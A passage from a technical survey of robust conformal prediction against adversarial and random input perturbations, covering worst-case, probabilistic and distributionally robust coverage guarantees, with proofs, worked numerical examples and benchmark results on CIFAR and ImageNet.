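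Robots that move among other robots or people face a milder version of this problem. When a robot keeps a wider distance because its predictions are uncertain, the others move differently. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalibrate repeatedly as the others react, and give conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent compared with other conformal methods. Those agents react to the robot but are not trying to make its predictions fail. An attacker can behave predictably while the user collects calibration data, then change tactics once the new threshold is in place.

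## What does worst-case robust coverage guarantee, and what does it leave open?

An attacker who changes tactics after calibration can defeat any threshold designed for one particular attack. Worst-case robust coverage does not require predicting the attack, because it accounts for every input within the perturbation budget. Gendler and colleagues introduced this guarantee for conformal prediction, and later work has corrected its proofs and made it more efficient.

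### The definition

A predictor has worst-case robust coverage of 1 − α if

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ in B(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Here (X, Y) is the clean test case, B(X) is the ball of allowed inputs around X, and the probability is over the calibration set and the clean case. If α = 0.1, then for at least 90 percent of clean cases, no allowed change can remove the true label from the prediction set.

The words "for every x̃" have to be inside the probability. Suppose an attacker has ten patterns of pixel changes, and each image is vulnerable to exactly one of them, with a tenth of the images vulnerable to each. Adding any one pattern to every image leaves coverage at 90 percent, but an attacker who picks the right pattern for each image lowers it to zero. A guarantee of the form "for every pattern, coverage is at least 90 percent" would hold here, but it would not protect against this attacker.

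Papers don't always make this distinction clear. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) puts "for every perturbation" outside the probability, although its proof establishes the stronger statement. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* also puts it outside, but lets the perturbation depend on the case. If the prediction sets involve no randomness, that definition is as strong as the one above, because it allows a damaging perturbation to be chosen in every case where one exists.

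### Proof of the guarantee

Suppose no allowed change to an input can raise any label's score by more than M. Gendler and colleagues then replace the threshold q with q + M.

1. The clean case is exchangeable with the calibration data, so its true label scores at most q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever this happens, the true label scores at most q + M on every altered version of the input, so it stays in the prediction set.

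The second step involves no probability. It holds for all the inputs in the ball at once, which is what the definition requires.

With q = 0.60 and M = 0.15, the new threshold is 0.75. If the true label of a clean photograph scores 0.58, an attacker can raise the score to at most 0.73, so the new threshold keeps a label that the old one could have excluded. If the label scores 0.65 on the clean photograph, the attacker may be able to raise the score to 0.80, which excludes the label. The proof allows for this, because at most 10 percent of clean cases score above 0.60.

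The higher threshold must apply to every input because nobody can tell which ones an attacker has altered, so prediction sets can grow even on clean inputs. If the score is one minus the label's probability, a label now enters the set with a probability of at least 0.25, down from 0.40, so a set can hold up to four labels instead of two. Coverage on clean inputs also rises above the target, because the sets now include true labels that score between 0.60 and 0.75.

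The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the model, the calibration data, q or M, because every input the attacker can choose lies in the ball, and step 2 applies to every input there. For the same reason, it covers attack methods not yet invented. It also covers weaker attacks, because a smaller ball lies inside a larger one.

A single M treats every input as equally fragile. Zargarbashi and colleagues generalised the argument in 2024 by bounding the score separately at each input. For each label, the user finds the lowest score over all the clean inputs that the received input could have come from, and includes the label if that score is at most q. The true clean input is one of these candidates, so the lowest score for the true label cannot exceed that label's score on the clean input. To find the candidates, the user has to reverse the attacker's possible changes. If the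 attacker can add up to 30 words to a document and delete up to 5, the user must consider deleting up to 30 and adding up to 5.

Jeary and colleagues also offer a version that does the extra computation during calibration instead of for each new input. Like the strategic method of Csillag and colleagues, it computes the threshold from the highest score that each calibration example could reach, in this case under any allowed change.

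### Finding a bound on the score

Nobody knows a useful M for most ordinary networks, so robust methods get one from randomized smoothing, a specially built network, or software that analyses the network.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and averages the scores. Two similar images produce heavily overlapping collections of noisy copies, so their average scores cannot differ much, whatever the network does. Gendler and colleagues use normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and define a new score,

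S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + noise, y)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. On this scale, a change of ℓ2 length r raises the score by at most M = r/σ. With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, M is 0.5, which would move a threshold of 0.60 on the original scale to 0.77. More noise makes M smaller, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

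Users can't average over all possible noise, so they estimate the average from a few hundred noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the original guarantee ignored the error in this estimate. Bounding the error for every calibration score is impractical, since 10,000 bounds that each hold with independent probability 0.999 all hold together with a probability of about 0.00005. Yan and colleagues instead treat the estimate itself as the score. The user estimates every score in the same way, so the scores remain exchangeable, and only the test case needs an error margin.

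With 256 noisy copies, the margin is about 0.12 on the original scale, and the procedure applies it twice. A threshold of 0.60 then becomes 0.97, and any threshold above about 0.64 rises above 1, the highest possible score. When Yan and colleagues applied this repair to Gendler's scores, the prediction sets contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

They then rescaled the scores so that fewer labels fall just above the threshold. This cut the average set size on CIFAR-10 to 2.3 labels at the same budget of 0.125. With both the rescaling and a tighter error bound, the ImageNet sets averaged 59 labels at a budget of 0.25. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.8 labels but took 16 times as much computation.

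A Lipschitz-bounded network has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. If its outputs move no further than its input does, and the score changes at most L times as fast as the outputs, then M = Lr. Computing this bound requires no sampling and takes almost no time. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* reports sets averaging 1.7 labels on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, with 94.9 percent coverage. On ImageNet, the sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels at a budget of 0.02, while a smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies returned every label. However, the user has to train such a network, and the method works only for ℓ2 distances. Networks built on standard attention, which include most language models, have no such overall limit.

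Neural-network verification software follows the range of possible input values through a trained network's layers and computes limits on every output. Jeary and colleagues use these limits to bound the scores, which also works for other norms and for numerical predictions. In one test, they predicted the total reward in a simulated game from its starting position, with a coverage target of 90 percent. An attack lowered vanilla conformal prediction's coverage to 74.5 percent. Their method had 98.5 percent coverage, but its intervals were about 75 percent longer. Verification is slow or imprecise for large networks, and even for their CIFAR-100 network it took about 7 seconds per image.

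A model that uses only features the attacker can't change, like the models Li retrained, doesn't need any of these methods, because M is then 0.

### The cost in set size

Jeary and colleagues compared several methods, each with a 90 percent coverage target, on images they attacked with PGD. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The smoothing column shows results for the repaired guarantee with rescaled scores.

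| Data | ℓ2 budget | Vanilla: coverage, labels | Verification: coverage, labels | Smoothing: coverage, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 87.8%, 1.7 | 98.6%, 4.5 | 98.3%, 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 92.5%, 26.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.02 | 88.6%, 38.2 | 95.8%, 72.5 | 93.1%, 90.6 |

These attacks lowered the coverage of vanilla conformal prediction by only one or two percentage points, while the sets with a verified guarantee were about two to three and a half times as large. Part of that increase protects against changes worse than those PGD found, and part comes from slack in the bounds, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

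The budgets are also small. An ℓ2 distance of 0.03 is enough to change about 58 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image by one step each on the 0–255 scale. Gendler's attack, which cut coverage to about 30 percent, used a budget four times as large.

Rankings of these methods depend heavily on the network. Smoothing's prediction sets averaged 8.4 labels in the table but 2.3 in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, even though their perturbation budget was larger. Their network was trained on noisy images, and they also used much more noise. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* found smaller sets with smoothing than with verification or Lipschitz bounds, but it used a vision transformer with 97.9 percent accuracy.

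### Auditing a vanilla predictor

A user who finds these sets too large can keep the ordinary threshold and use M to calculate how much an attack could reduce coverage. Gendler and colleagues calculated this from the share of calibration scores at or below q − M, which is 0.45 in the example.

This estimate is reasonable, but it is not a guaranteed bound. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* points out that the share varies from one calibration set to the next, while the average coverage is a fixed number. If that number is 72 percent, a share of 70 percent is a correct lower bound, but a share of 76 percent is not. The user also computes q from the same scores, so the share is not an independent check on q. The 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the mistake of treating this estimate as a guaranteed bound.

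The 2025 correction uses fresh data.

1. The user computes q from the calibration set and then leaves it unchanged.
2. The user draws m new labelled examples, independently and from the same distribution.
3. For each budget, the user counts the new examples whose true label would stay in the set under every allowed change.
4. The user lowers this share to allow for chance, using the binomial distribution.

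The result holds for all budgets at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. As the budget grows, the share of safe examples can only fall, so it is enough to control the error at m − 1 points along the way. Suppose 3,500 of 5,000 new examples are safe at some budget. With δ = 0.0001, the guaranteed coverage at that budget is about 66 percent instead of 70. (The proofs in the appendix subtract a further 1/m, which the main theorem leaves out. Here that is 0.02 percentage points.)

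Such an audit applies to the threshold in use, whereas the usual conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets. The user can read off the coverage for any attack budget without having to guess the budget in advance. But the audit still needs a bound on the score, because trying out attacks may miss the most damaging one.

### Robustness from one noisy copy

Smoothing with hundreds of noisy copies takes a lot of computation for large models. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* shows how to get a guarantee from a single noisy copy of each image. The user adds one random draw of noise to each calibration image, computes the scores, and sets the threshold for a higher coverage level than the target. The user then adds one fresh draw of noise to each new image. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a large model, this took just under 3 minutes, compared with nearly 6 hours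 for an earlier smoothing method that gave sets of similar size.

The proof bounds the probability of coverage instead of the score.

1. For a given clean case and threshold, let β be the probability, over the noise in the test image, that the set contains the true label. The average of β is at least the coverage level used in calibration.
2. An attack of size r can lower β to Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ) at worst. This is the smoothing bound again, applied to the event that the label is in the set.
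3. The function in step 2 is convex, so its average over cases is at least its value at the average β.

Suppose half the cases have β = 1, the other half have β = 0.8, and r/σ is 0.5. At worst, the attack leaves the first half at 1 and lowers the second to about 0.63, for an average of 0.82. The guaranteed average is lower, at 0.78, because it is calculated only from the overall average of 0.9 before the attack.

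To guarantee 90 percent coverage under attack with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the user calibrates at 96.3 percent. The table shows results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 budget | Calibration level required | Coverage, clean images | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 100% | 10.0 |

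The prediction sets in the last row contain every label largely because the calibration sets had only about 205 images, while a finite threshold at the 99.7 percent level requires about 370.

The randomness changes the meaning of the guarantee. For one particular draw of noise, some allowed change may well remove the true label, so the definition at the start of this section does not apply. What the method bounds is

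average over clean cases of [the lowest probability, over the noise, that any allowed input can give the true label of being in the set] ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses the worst input for each case, but only if the attacker chooses it before the user draws the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can search for the most damaging change just as with an ordinary network, because the prediction then depends on one known, shifted version of the image. Reusing the same noise to make results repeatable creates this weakness. The repair by Yan and colleagues also needs unpredictable noise, because its error margin is valid only if the noise is independent of the attacker's input.

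Fresh noise for each query is enough, so the user doesn't have to keep a permanent secret. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state this in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* for a related method, in which the attacker knows everything about the model except the future noise. But fresh noise also gives an attacker repeated chances. If the true label stays in the set with probability 0.9 on each draw, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one set that omits it.

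### Selection attacks still work

Step 1 of the proof of worst-case robust coverage assumes that the clean case is drawn at random. An attacker who chooses the clean case breaks that assumption without changing a pixel. Even with the threshold raised to 0.75, the prediction set for a photograph whose true label scores 0.80 leaves out that label, and an attacker can choose to submit nothing but such photographs.

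Robust sets make these photographs rarer. At a budget of 0.25, the single-copy method missed 3.4 percent of clean images, so 10,000 natural images would contain about 340 misses instead of 1,000. But the attacker can also select a case and then alter it. Under the guarantee, up to 10 percent of clean cases can be vulnerable to some change within the budget. If the attacker submits only altered versions of those cases, coverage could be zero, as it was for vanilla conformal prediction.

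The 2026 work by Zargarbashi and colleagues has the same limit. It uses conformal methods to decide, with less computation, whether a classifier's answer could have changed under attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.14, the decision took one run of the network instead of 1,950, and the error rate was 2.3 percent, below the 5 percent the user had allowed. The altered input need not be exchangeable with the calibration data, but the clean input behind it must be. The guarantee applies to the average error rate over such inputs, not separately to each input or class.

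The guarantee covers only inputs close to a randomly drawn case. An attacker may also submit an input that wasn't made by altering such a case, such as a computer-generated pattern. A small perturbation budget doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who chooses the starting input doesn't need to alter it.

### Choosing the right budget

If the attacker can make larger changes than the user allowed for, the promised coverage is no longer guaranteed. In the example with q = 0.60, if the attacker can raise scores by 0.30 instead of 0.15, only true labels with clean scores of at most 0.45 are certain to stay in the set. With the single-copy method and σ = 0.5, a user who plans for a budget of 0.25 but faces 0.50 is still guaranteed 78 percent coverage.

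The distance also has to suit the attack. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but can change thousands of colour values and move the image far outside a small ℓ2 ball. The false peer messages in Hu and Su's experiment added whole sentences to the prompt, and a limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent for added text. A very large budget makes the prediction sets larger and may admit changes that alter the correct label, which would violate an assumption of the proof.

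A coverage guarantee for test inputs perturbed within a fixed budget does not extend to corrupted calibration data. However, Zargarbashi and colleagues showed in 2024 that their defences against evasion (perturbed test inputs) and poisoning (corrupted calibration data) can be combined.

### Groups without protection and sets without a size limit

Worst-case robust coverage is still marginal, meaning it is an average over test cases and calibration sets. The uncovered cases could therefore all belong to one group, and a user with an unlucky calibration set may get coverage below the target.

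The guarantee does not limit the size of the sets either. The smoothing methods that returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels had perfect robust coverage. Set size can also vary widely between images, which an average does not show. With the single-copy method and a budget of 0.06, ImageNet sets averaged 14 labels, but 43 percent of them had at most five.

Raising the threshold helps an attacker who wants to make the sets larger. In the example with M = 0.15, an attacker may also be able to lower a wrong label's score by 0.15. The attack could then add wrong labels with clean scores of up to 0.75 under the ordinary threshold of 0.60, and up to 0.90 under the robust threshold of 0.75.

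## Is it enough to cover most perturbations instead of all of them?

Worst-case robust coverage makes prediction sets larger because it allows for every perturbation in the ball, including ones that random noise would almost never produce. A user who expects only random noise could accept a weaker guarantee. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed training classifiers to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to conformal prediction in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*. The resulting guarantee suits random noise, such as camera noise, but it can hold even when an attacker brings coverage to zero.

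### The definition

A predictor has probabilistically robust coverage of 1 − α if

P(Y ∈ C(X + ε)) ≥ 1 − α,

where chance draws the perturbation ε from a stated distribution, independently of the case (X, Y). The probability is over the calibration set, the clean case and the perturbation. A simple choice of distribution is uniform noise over the ball of radius r.

The noise in this definition comes from an outside source, such as a camera sensor, whereas in randomized smoothing the user adds it. Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that a method that uses random noise is not necessarily meant to achieve probabilistic robustness.

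Worst-case robust coverage implies probabilistic robust coverage, but the converse is false. If the true label stays in the prediction set for every input in the ball, it also stays there for any input drawn at random from it. A worst-case guarantee of 90 percent therefore gives at least 90 percent coverage under any noise that stays within the ball.

### When 1 percent of the ball breaks coverage

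Suppose the prediction sets cover 91 percent of clean cases, and for each covered case, the perturbations that would remove the true label fill 1 percent of the ball. A uniformly random perturbation leaves the label in the set with probability 0.99, so coverage under random noise is at least 0.91 × 0.99, or 90.09 percent. The predictor therefore satisfies a 90 percent probabilistic guarantee, but an attacker who can find the 1 percent region for each case can reduce coverage to zero.

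The attacker violates the premise that the perturbation is independent of the case. PGD, for example, computes its perturbation from the input, the true label and the model. Even a guarantee for every noise distribution would not help if it required the noise to be independent of the case, as the earlier example with ten patterns of pixel changes shows.

Even an attacker without access to the model's gradients can find a region this large by trying random perturbations, provided they can see when one works. In the example, 20 tries per case lower coverage to 74 percent, 100 tries to 33 percent and 300 tries to 4 percent.

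### Small regions can be very close

A region that fills 1 percent of the ball may sound remote, but in images it is usually near the centre. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For a classifier with a flat decision boundary, the distance from a clean image to the nearest error is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed noise on each colour value, and μ is the error rate under that noise. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction of the boundary, so noise barely moves the image towards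 it. An attacker can go straight there.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula still predicted the distance to the nearest known error fairly well for most images on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

The same geometry applies to prediction sets if "error" means an input whose set omits the true label. With uniform noise in a ball with the dimension of a CIFAR image, an error region that has a flat boundary and fills 1 percent of the ball begins only about 4 percent of the way from the centre to the edge. A region that begins halfway to the edge fills less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the ball. Random testing would never find that region, but an attacker who can choose any point in the ball can reach it.

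Ordinary classifiers show the same gap between random noise and attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its random perturbations changed each colour value by up to 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, or about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Correctly classified images that survive at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
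|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

Training with random noise helped against random noise but not against AutoAttack. Adversarial training helped against both, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for random perturbations. The table shows accuracy rather than coverage, but a prediction set that usually contains only the top label would be vulnerable in the same way.

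### The quantile-of-quantiles algorithm

Ghosh and colleagues achieve probabilistically robust coverage by using two quantiles, one over the perturbations of each example and one over the examples. The user divides the permitted error between the two by choosing a number s between 0 and α. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Set the level across cases to 1 − α + s = 95 percent, and the level within each ball to (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) = 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7 percent.
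2. Draw 128 random perturbations of each calibration example, and compute the true label's score for each one.
3. For each example, take the 94.7 percent quantile of these scores, which is the 123rd smallest of the 128.
4. Take the 95 percent quantile of the resulting n numbers as the threshold q. With n = 99, this is the 95th smallest.
5. For a new input, include every label that scores at most q, as usual.

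In the idealised version with exact quantiles, at least 95 percent of cases have a within-ball quantile at or below q. For each of those cases, at least 94.7 percent of perturbations leave the true label in the set. Coverage is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90, even if the remaining cases are never covered.

Ghosh and colleagues prove their theorem for exact quantiles and show separately that the estimation error shrinks as the samples grow. A simple argument also gives a finite-sample bound here. If we also drew 128 perturbations of the test case, their 123rd smallest score would exceed q with probability at most 5 percent, by exchangeability. The score under the perturbation that actually occurs exceeds that 123rd score with probability at most 6/129, or 4.7 percent. The prediction set can exclude the true label only if at least one of these events occurs, so coverage is at least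 90.3 percent.

The choice of s determines how the misses may be spread. At s = 0.1, the level across cases is 100 percent, which puts every label in every set. At s = 0, the level within each ball is 100 percent, and Ghosh and colleagues say this recovers the worst-case method. This holds only for exact quantiles, and even then only up to perturbations of probability zero. With 128 draws, the algorithm uses the highest sampled score. If the breaking region fills 1 percent of the ball, all 128 draws miss it for 28 percent of examples.

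A user who only needs the coverage in the definition can add one random perturbation to each calibration example and then run ordinary conformal prediction. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* proves, as a step toward its worst-case bound, that independent noise leaves the examples exchangeable, so coverage on noisy test inputs is at least 90 percent. With enough data, this method gives the lowest threshold that reaches the target, so the quantile-of-quantiles algorithm can't produce smaller sets with the same score. The algorithm does add control within each ball. Under the simpler method, the prediction set for every case could omit the true label under 10 percent of perturbations, while the algorithm limits this to 5.3 percent for at least 95 percent of cases.

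### Results under random noise and under attack

Ghosh and colleagues compared their algorithm with vanilla conformal prediction and with Gendler's smoothing method, but not with the simpler method above. They targeted 90 percent coverage, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 for ImageNet.

The tests with random noise used ordinary networks and 128 perturbations of each test image. Vanilla conformal prediction fell short of the target coverage. The smoothing method's coverage was well above 90 percent, and with APS its sets averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. The quantile-of-quantiles algorithm kept coverage close to 90 percent with sets about 20 labels smaller on both datasets.

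The adversarial tests used PGD attacks and networks trained on noisy images. Vanilla conformal prediction had coverage below 80 percent on all three data sets, while the smoothing method had coverage above 95 percent. The new algorithm's coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its prediction sets had over 10 fewer labels than the smoothing method's.

No theorem supports the apparent protection against attackers in this second result. Much of the robustness may come from the networks. On CIFAR-100, training with noise had raised accuracy under PGD from 12 to 42 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 71 to 58 percent. The attacks also differed. Vanilla conformal prediction was tested against PGD aimed at the ordinary network, while the other two methods were tested against a version designed for classifiers that average over noise. The new algorithm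 does not average over noise at test time, so an attack aimed directly at its scores might do more damage.

The reduction in set size is also out of date because the comparison used the original version of smoothing. Yan and colleagues have since repaired its guarantee, and later work has made worst-case sets smaller.

### When the noise differs from the stated distribution

Even without an attacker, the guarantee holds only for the stated noise. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated with perturbations of length up to 0.125 and tested with random perturbations of length up to 1, 2 and 3. Coverage fell as the test limit rose.

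The correction for a mismatch of size d adds d to the level within each ball. With d = 0.02, the 94.7 percent level becomes 96.7 percent. The stated condition limits the difference in density at each point, but the argument needs a limit on total variation distance. For a 90 percent target, the correction requires including every label when that distance is 0.1 or more, and an attacker who always picks one particular perturbation for a case is at distance 1 from uniform noise.

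Natural changes missing from the calibration data can be as damaging as attacks. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-C, which contains similar photographs with artificial blur, contrast loss and other corruptions.

| Corruption | Coverage, severity 3 | Coverage, severity 5 | Empty sets, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.1% | 74.6% | 10.3% |
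| Defocus blur | 50.0% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| Contrast | 60.0% | 5.3% | 75.7% |

Small random changes to each pixel do not resemble severe contrast loss, so calibrating with uniform noise in a small ball would give no guarantee for images with such loss. A user who expects low contrast should calibrate on low-contrast images.

### When the weaker guarantee is reasonable

Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for models in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Safety engineers already work this way, for example by specifying a tolerable probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system will fail when it is needed. A factory camera that photographs parts on a conveyor belt is a similar case, because nobody chooses the dust and sensor noise to make the model fail. Zhao associates probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability,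 and worst-case robustness with security.

The weaker requirement can also be easier to meet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a high-dimensional theoretical setting where a classifier can withstand most perturbations and still match the best possible clean accuracy, while analogous results for worst-case robustness show a loss in clean accuracy. Finding the worst perturbation of a neural network's input is also a hard optimisation problem. In conformal prediction, the prediction sets can be smaller because the threshold does not have to allow for rare perturbations.

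An attacker who gets one attempt, without access to the model or a similar one, may do little better than random noise. If the attacker makes at most k random attempts, the user can calibrate on the highest score among k random perturbations of each example. This restores the coverage guarantee as long as the attacker draws perturbations from the same distribution.

A user can check some of these conditions. Testing on fresh labelled examples with simulated noise shows whether coverage reaches the target and how large the prediction sets are. Repeated photographs of the same object show how a camera's noise varies, including whether it gets worse in the dark. If it does, the noise depends on the image, but calibration still works if the calibration data reproduce that dependence. The user has to keep measuring after deployment because the noise can change, for example when the lens gets dirty.

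If 1,000 random perturbations of an image all leave the true label in the prediction set, the user can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of such perturbations would remove it. That is good evidence about sensor noise, but it does not show whether an attacker is searching for a perturbation that removes the label, and the attacker needs only one. Limiting queries can stop repeated attempts on the deployed system, but not practice on a similar model. The best evidence that nobody is searching is control over the source of the inputs, which a factory has with its own cameras but a service that accepts uploads from strangers does not.

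## What does coverage over a range of distributions add, and how do the guarantees compare?

Worst-case and probabilistic robustness both require the clean case to be drawn at random, so neither protects against an attacker who chooses that case. Distributionally robust coverage relaxes this requirement by allowing the whole distribution of test cases to change, as long as it stays within a stated distance of the distribution that produced the calibration data. Which attacks this covers depends on how the user measures distance.

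### The definition

Let P be the distribution of the calibration examples. A predictor has distributionally robust coverage of 1 − α with radius R if

Q(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution Q within distance R of P,

where chance draws the test case (X, Y) from Q, and the probability also averages over calibration sets. The distributions that meet the condition form a ball around P. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, set this goal for conformal prediction and showed how to reach it by raising the threshold.

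The attacker now chooses Q, the distribution of test cases. Adding noise to every photograph, submitting rare species more often and replacing one case in twenty with a forgery all change Q. The guarantee is only for average coverage under Q, so some cases can still fail every time.

### Four ways to measure distance

An f-divergence compares how likely each case is under Q and under P. It applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the likelihood ratio and averages the result over P:

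D(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)].

If Q and P are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Setting f(z) = z ln z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(z) = (z − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. The definition in Ai and Ren (2024), *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

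Total variation distance, which limited the loss of coverage in the bound by Barber and colleagues, is also the smallest share of cases that one has to replace to turn P into Q. To write this as a formula, draw a case Z from P and a case Z′ from Q together, in any way that gives each the right distribution. Such a joint draw is a coupling. Then

TV(P, Q) = the smallest possible Pr(Z ≠ Z′) over all couplings.

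The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures how far cases have to move instead of how many have to change:

W∞(P, Q) = the smallest r for which some coupling has Pr(‖Z − Z′‖ > r) = 0.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines the two. It ignores moves of up to r and counts the share of cases that have to move further:

LP_r(P, Q) = the smallest possible Pr(‖Z − Z′‖ > r) over all couplings.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, study the ball of distributions for which this share is at most ρ. They prove that every distribution in the ball can be produced by moving each case by at most r and then replacing a share of at most ρ with anything. The moves and replacements may depend on the case. Setting r = 0 gives the total variation ball, and setting ρ = 0 gives the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

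The table compares two attacks. The first moves every case by r, into a region where natural cases never occur. The second is the selection attack on a predictor that misses 10 percent of natural cases.

| Distance from natural data | Small move of every case | Selection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | Infinite | ln 10, about 2.3 |
| χ² | Infinite | 9 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.9 |
| ∞-Wasserstein | At most r | Usually large, since covered cases have to become missed ones |
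| Lévy–Prokhorov, ignoring moves up to r | 0 | 0.9, if no missed case lies within r of a covered one |

### The perturbation attack as a Wasserstein ball

If an attacker changes each input by at most r and leaves the label unchanged, pairing each clean case with its altered version gives a coupling in which no pair is more than r apart. The attacked distribution is therefore within ∞-Wasserstein distance r of the original.

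Conversely, any distribution within that distance results from moving each natural case by at most r, possibly with some randomness. The ball therefore contains exactly the distributions that evasion attacks with perturbation budget r can produce, provided the distance counts a changed label as a move longer than r. Otherwise, the ball would also include distributions produced by changing labels. If the prediction sets involve no randomness and the attacker may choose Q after calibration, coverage over this ball is equivalent to worst-case robust coverage.

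*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses couplings to derive the same correction as the worst-case proof. If each test score is within ε of its paired clean score, adding ε to the threshold restores coverage.

### What a likelihood-based ball contains

Suppose every natural photograph has pixel values in whole steps from 0 to 255, but the system also accepts fractions. An attacker who adds half a step to a single pixel makes an invisible change, yet the resulting image has probability zero under P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacked distribution from P is then infinite, so no divergence ball of finite radius around P contains that distribution.

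Cauchois and colleagues place the ball around the distribution of scores, where attacked and clean cases often overlap. The divergence between two score distributions is never larger than the divergence between the data distributions that produced them, and it can be much smaller. The score ball can therefore include perturbation attacks that the data ball excludes. It still excludes an attack that gives even one true label in a thousand a score that never occurs on clean data.

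The selection attack lies within a Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius because it uses only natural cases. The likelihood ratio is 10 on the 10% of cases that the predictor misses and 0 on the rest, so the divergence is 0.1 × 10 × ln 10 = ln 10.

To find the threshold for a given radius R, Cauchois and colleagues show that only two outcomes matter: whether the score is at or below the threshold, or above it. If clean coverage is β, coverage under Q can fall to the smallest z for which

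z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ R.

For β = 0.9 and R = 0.01, z is about 0.855, so a mild shift lowers coverage by at most 4.5 percentage points. The user can restore 90 percent coverage by aiming for 93.7 percent on clean data. In the running example with 99 calibration scores, that means using the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th.

At R = ln 10, the formula gives z = 0 because the ball contains the full selection attack. To keep 90 percent coverage at this radius, the predictor may miss only about 4 in a trillion natural cases. A finite threshold at that miss rate requires about 260 billion calibration examples. Even then, an attacker could look for the new, much rarer misses and submit only those. That attack would have a divergence of about 26, far outside the ball.

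### The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold

Aolaritei and colleagues derive the exact worst case for the Lévy–Prokhorov ball from the distribution of the true labels' scores. Let F(t) be the probability that a clean score is at most t, and suppose the distribution of test scores lies in the ball that lets every score move by up to ε and a share ρ of them move any distance.

1. Pair each clean score with a test score so that at most a share ρ of the pairs are more than ε apart.
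2. If a clean score is at most q − ε and its partner is within ε of it, the test score is at most q, and the true label stays in the prediction set.
3. A share F(q − ε) of clean scores are low enough, and at most a share ρ of all the pairs can break the rule. Coverage is therefore at least F(q − ε) − ρ.
4. An attacker can get as close to this bound as they like by raising every score by ε, then moving a share ρ of the scores that are still at or below q to just above it.

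The worst-case coverage at threshold q is therefore

F(q − ε) − ρ,
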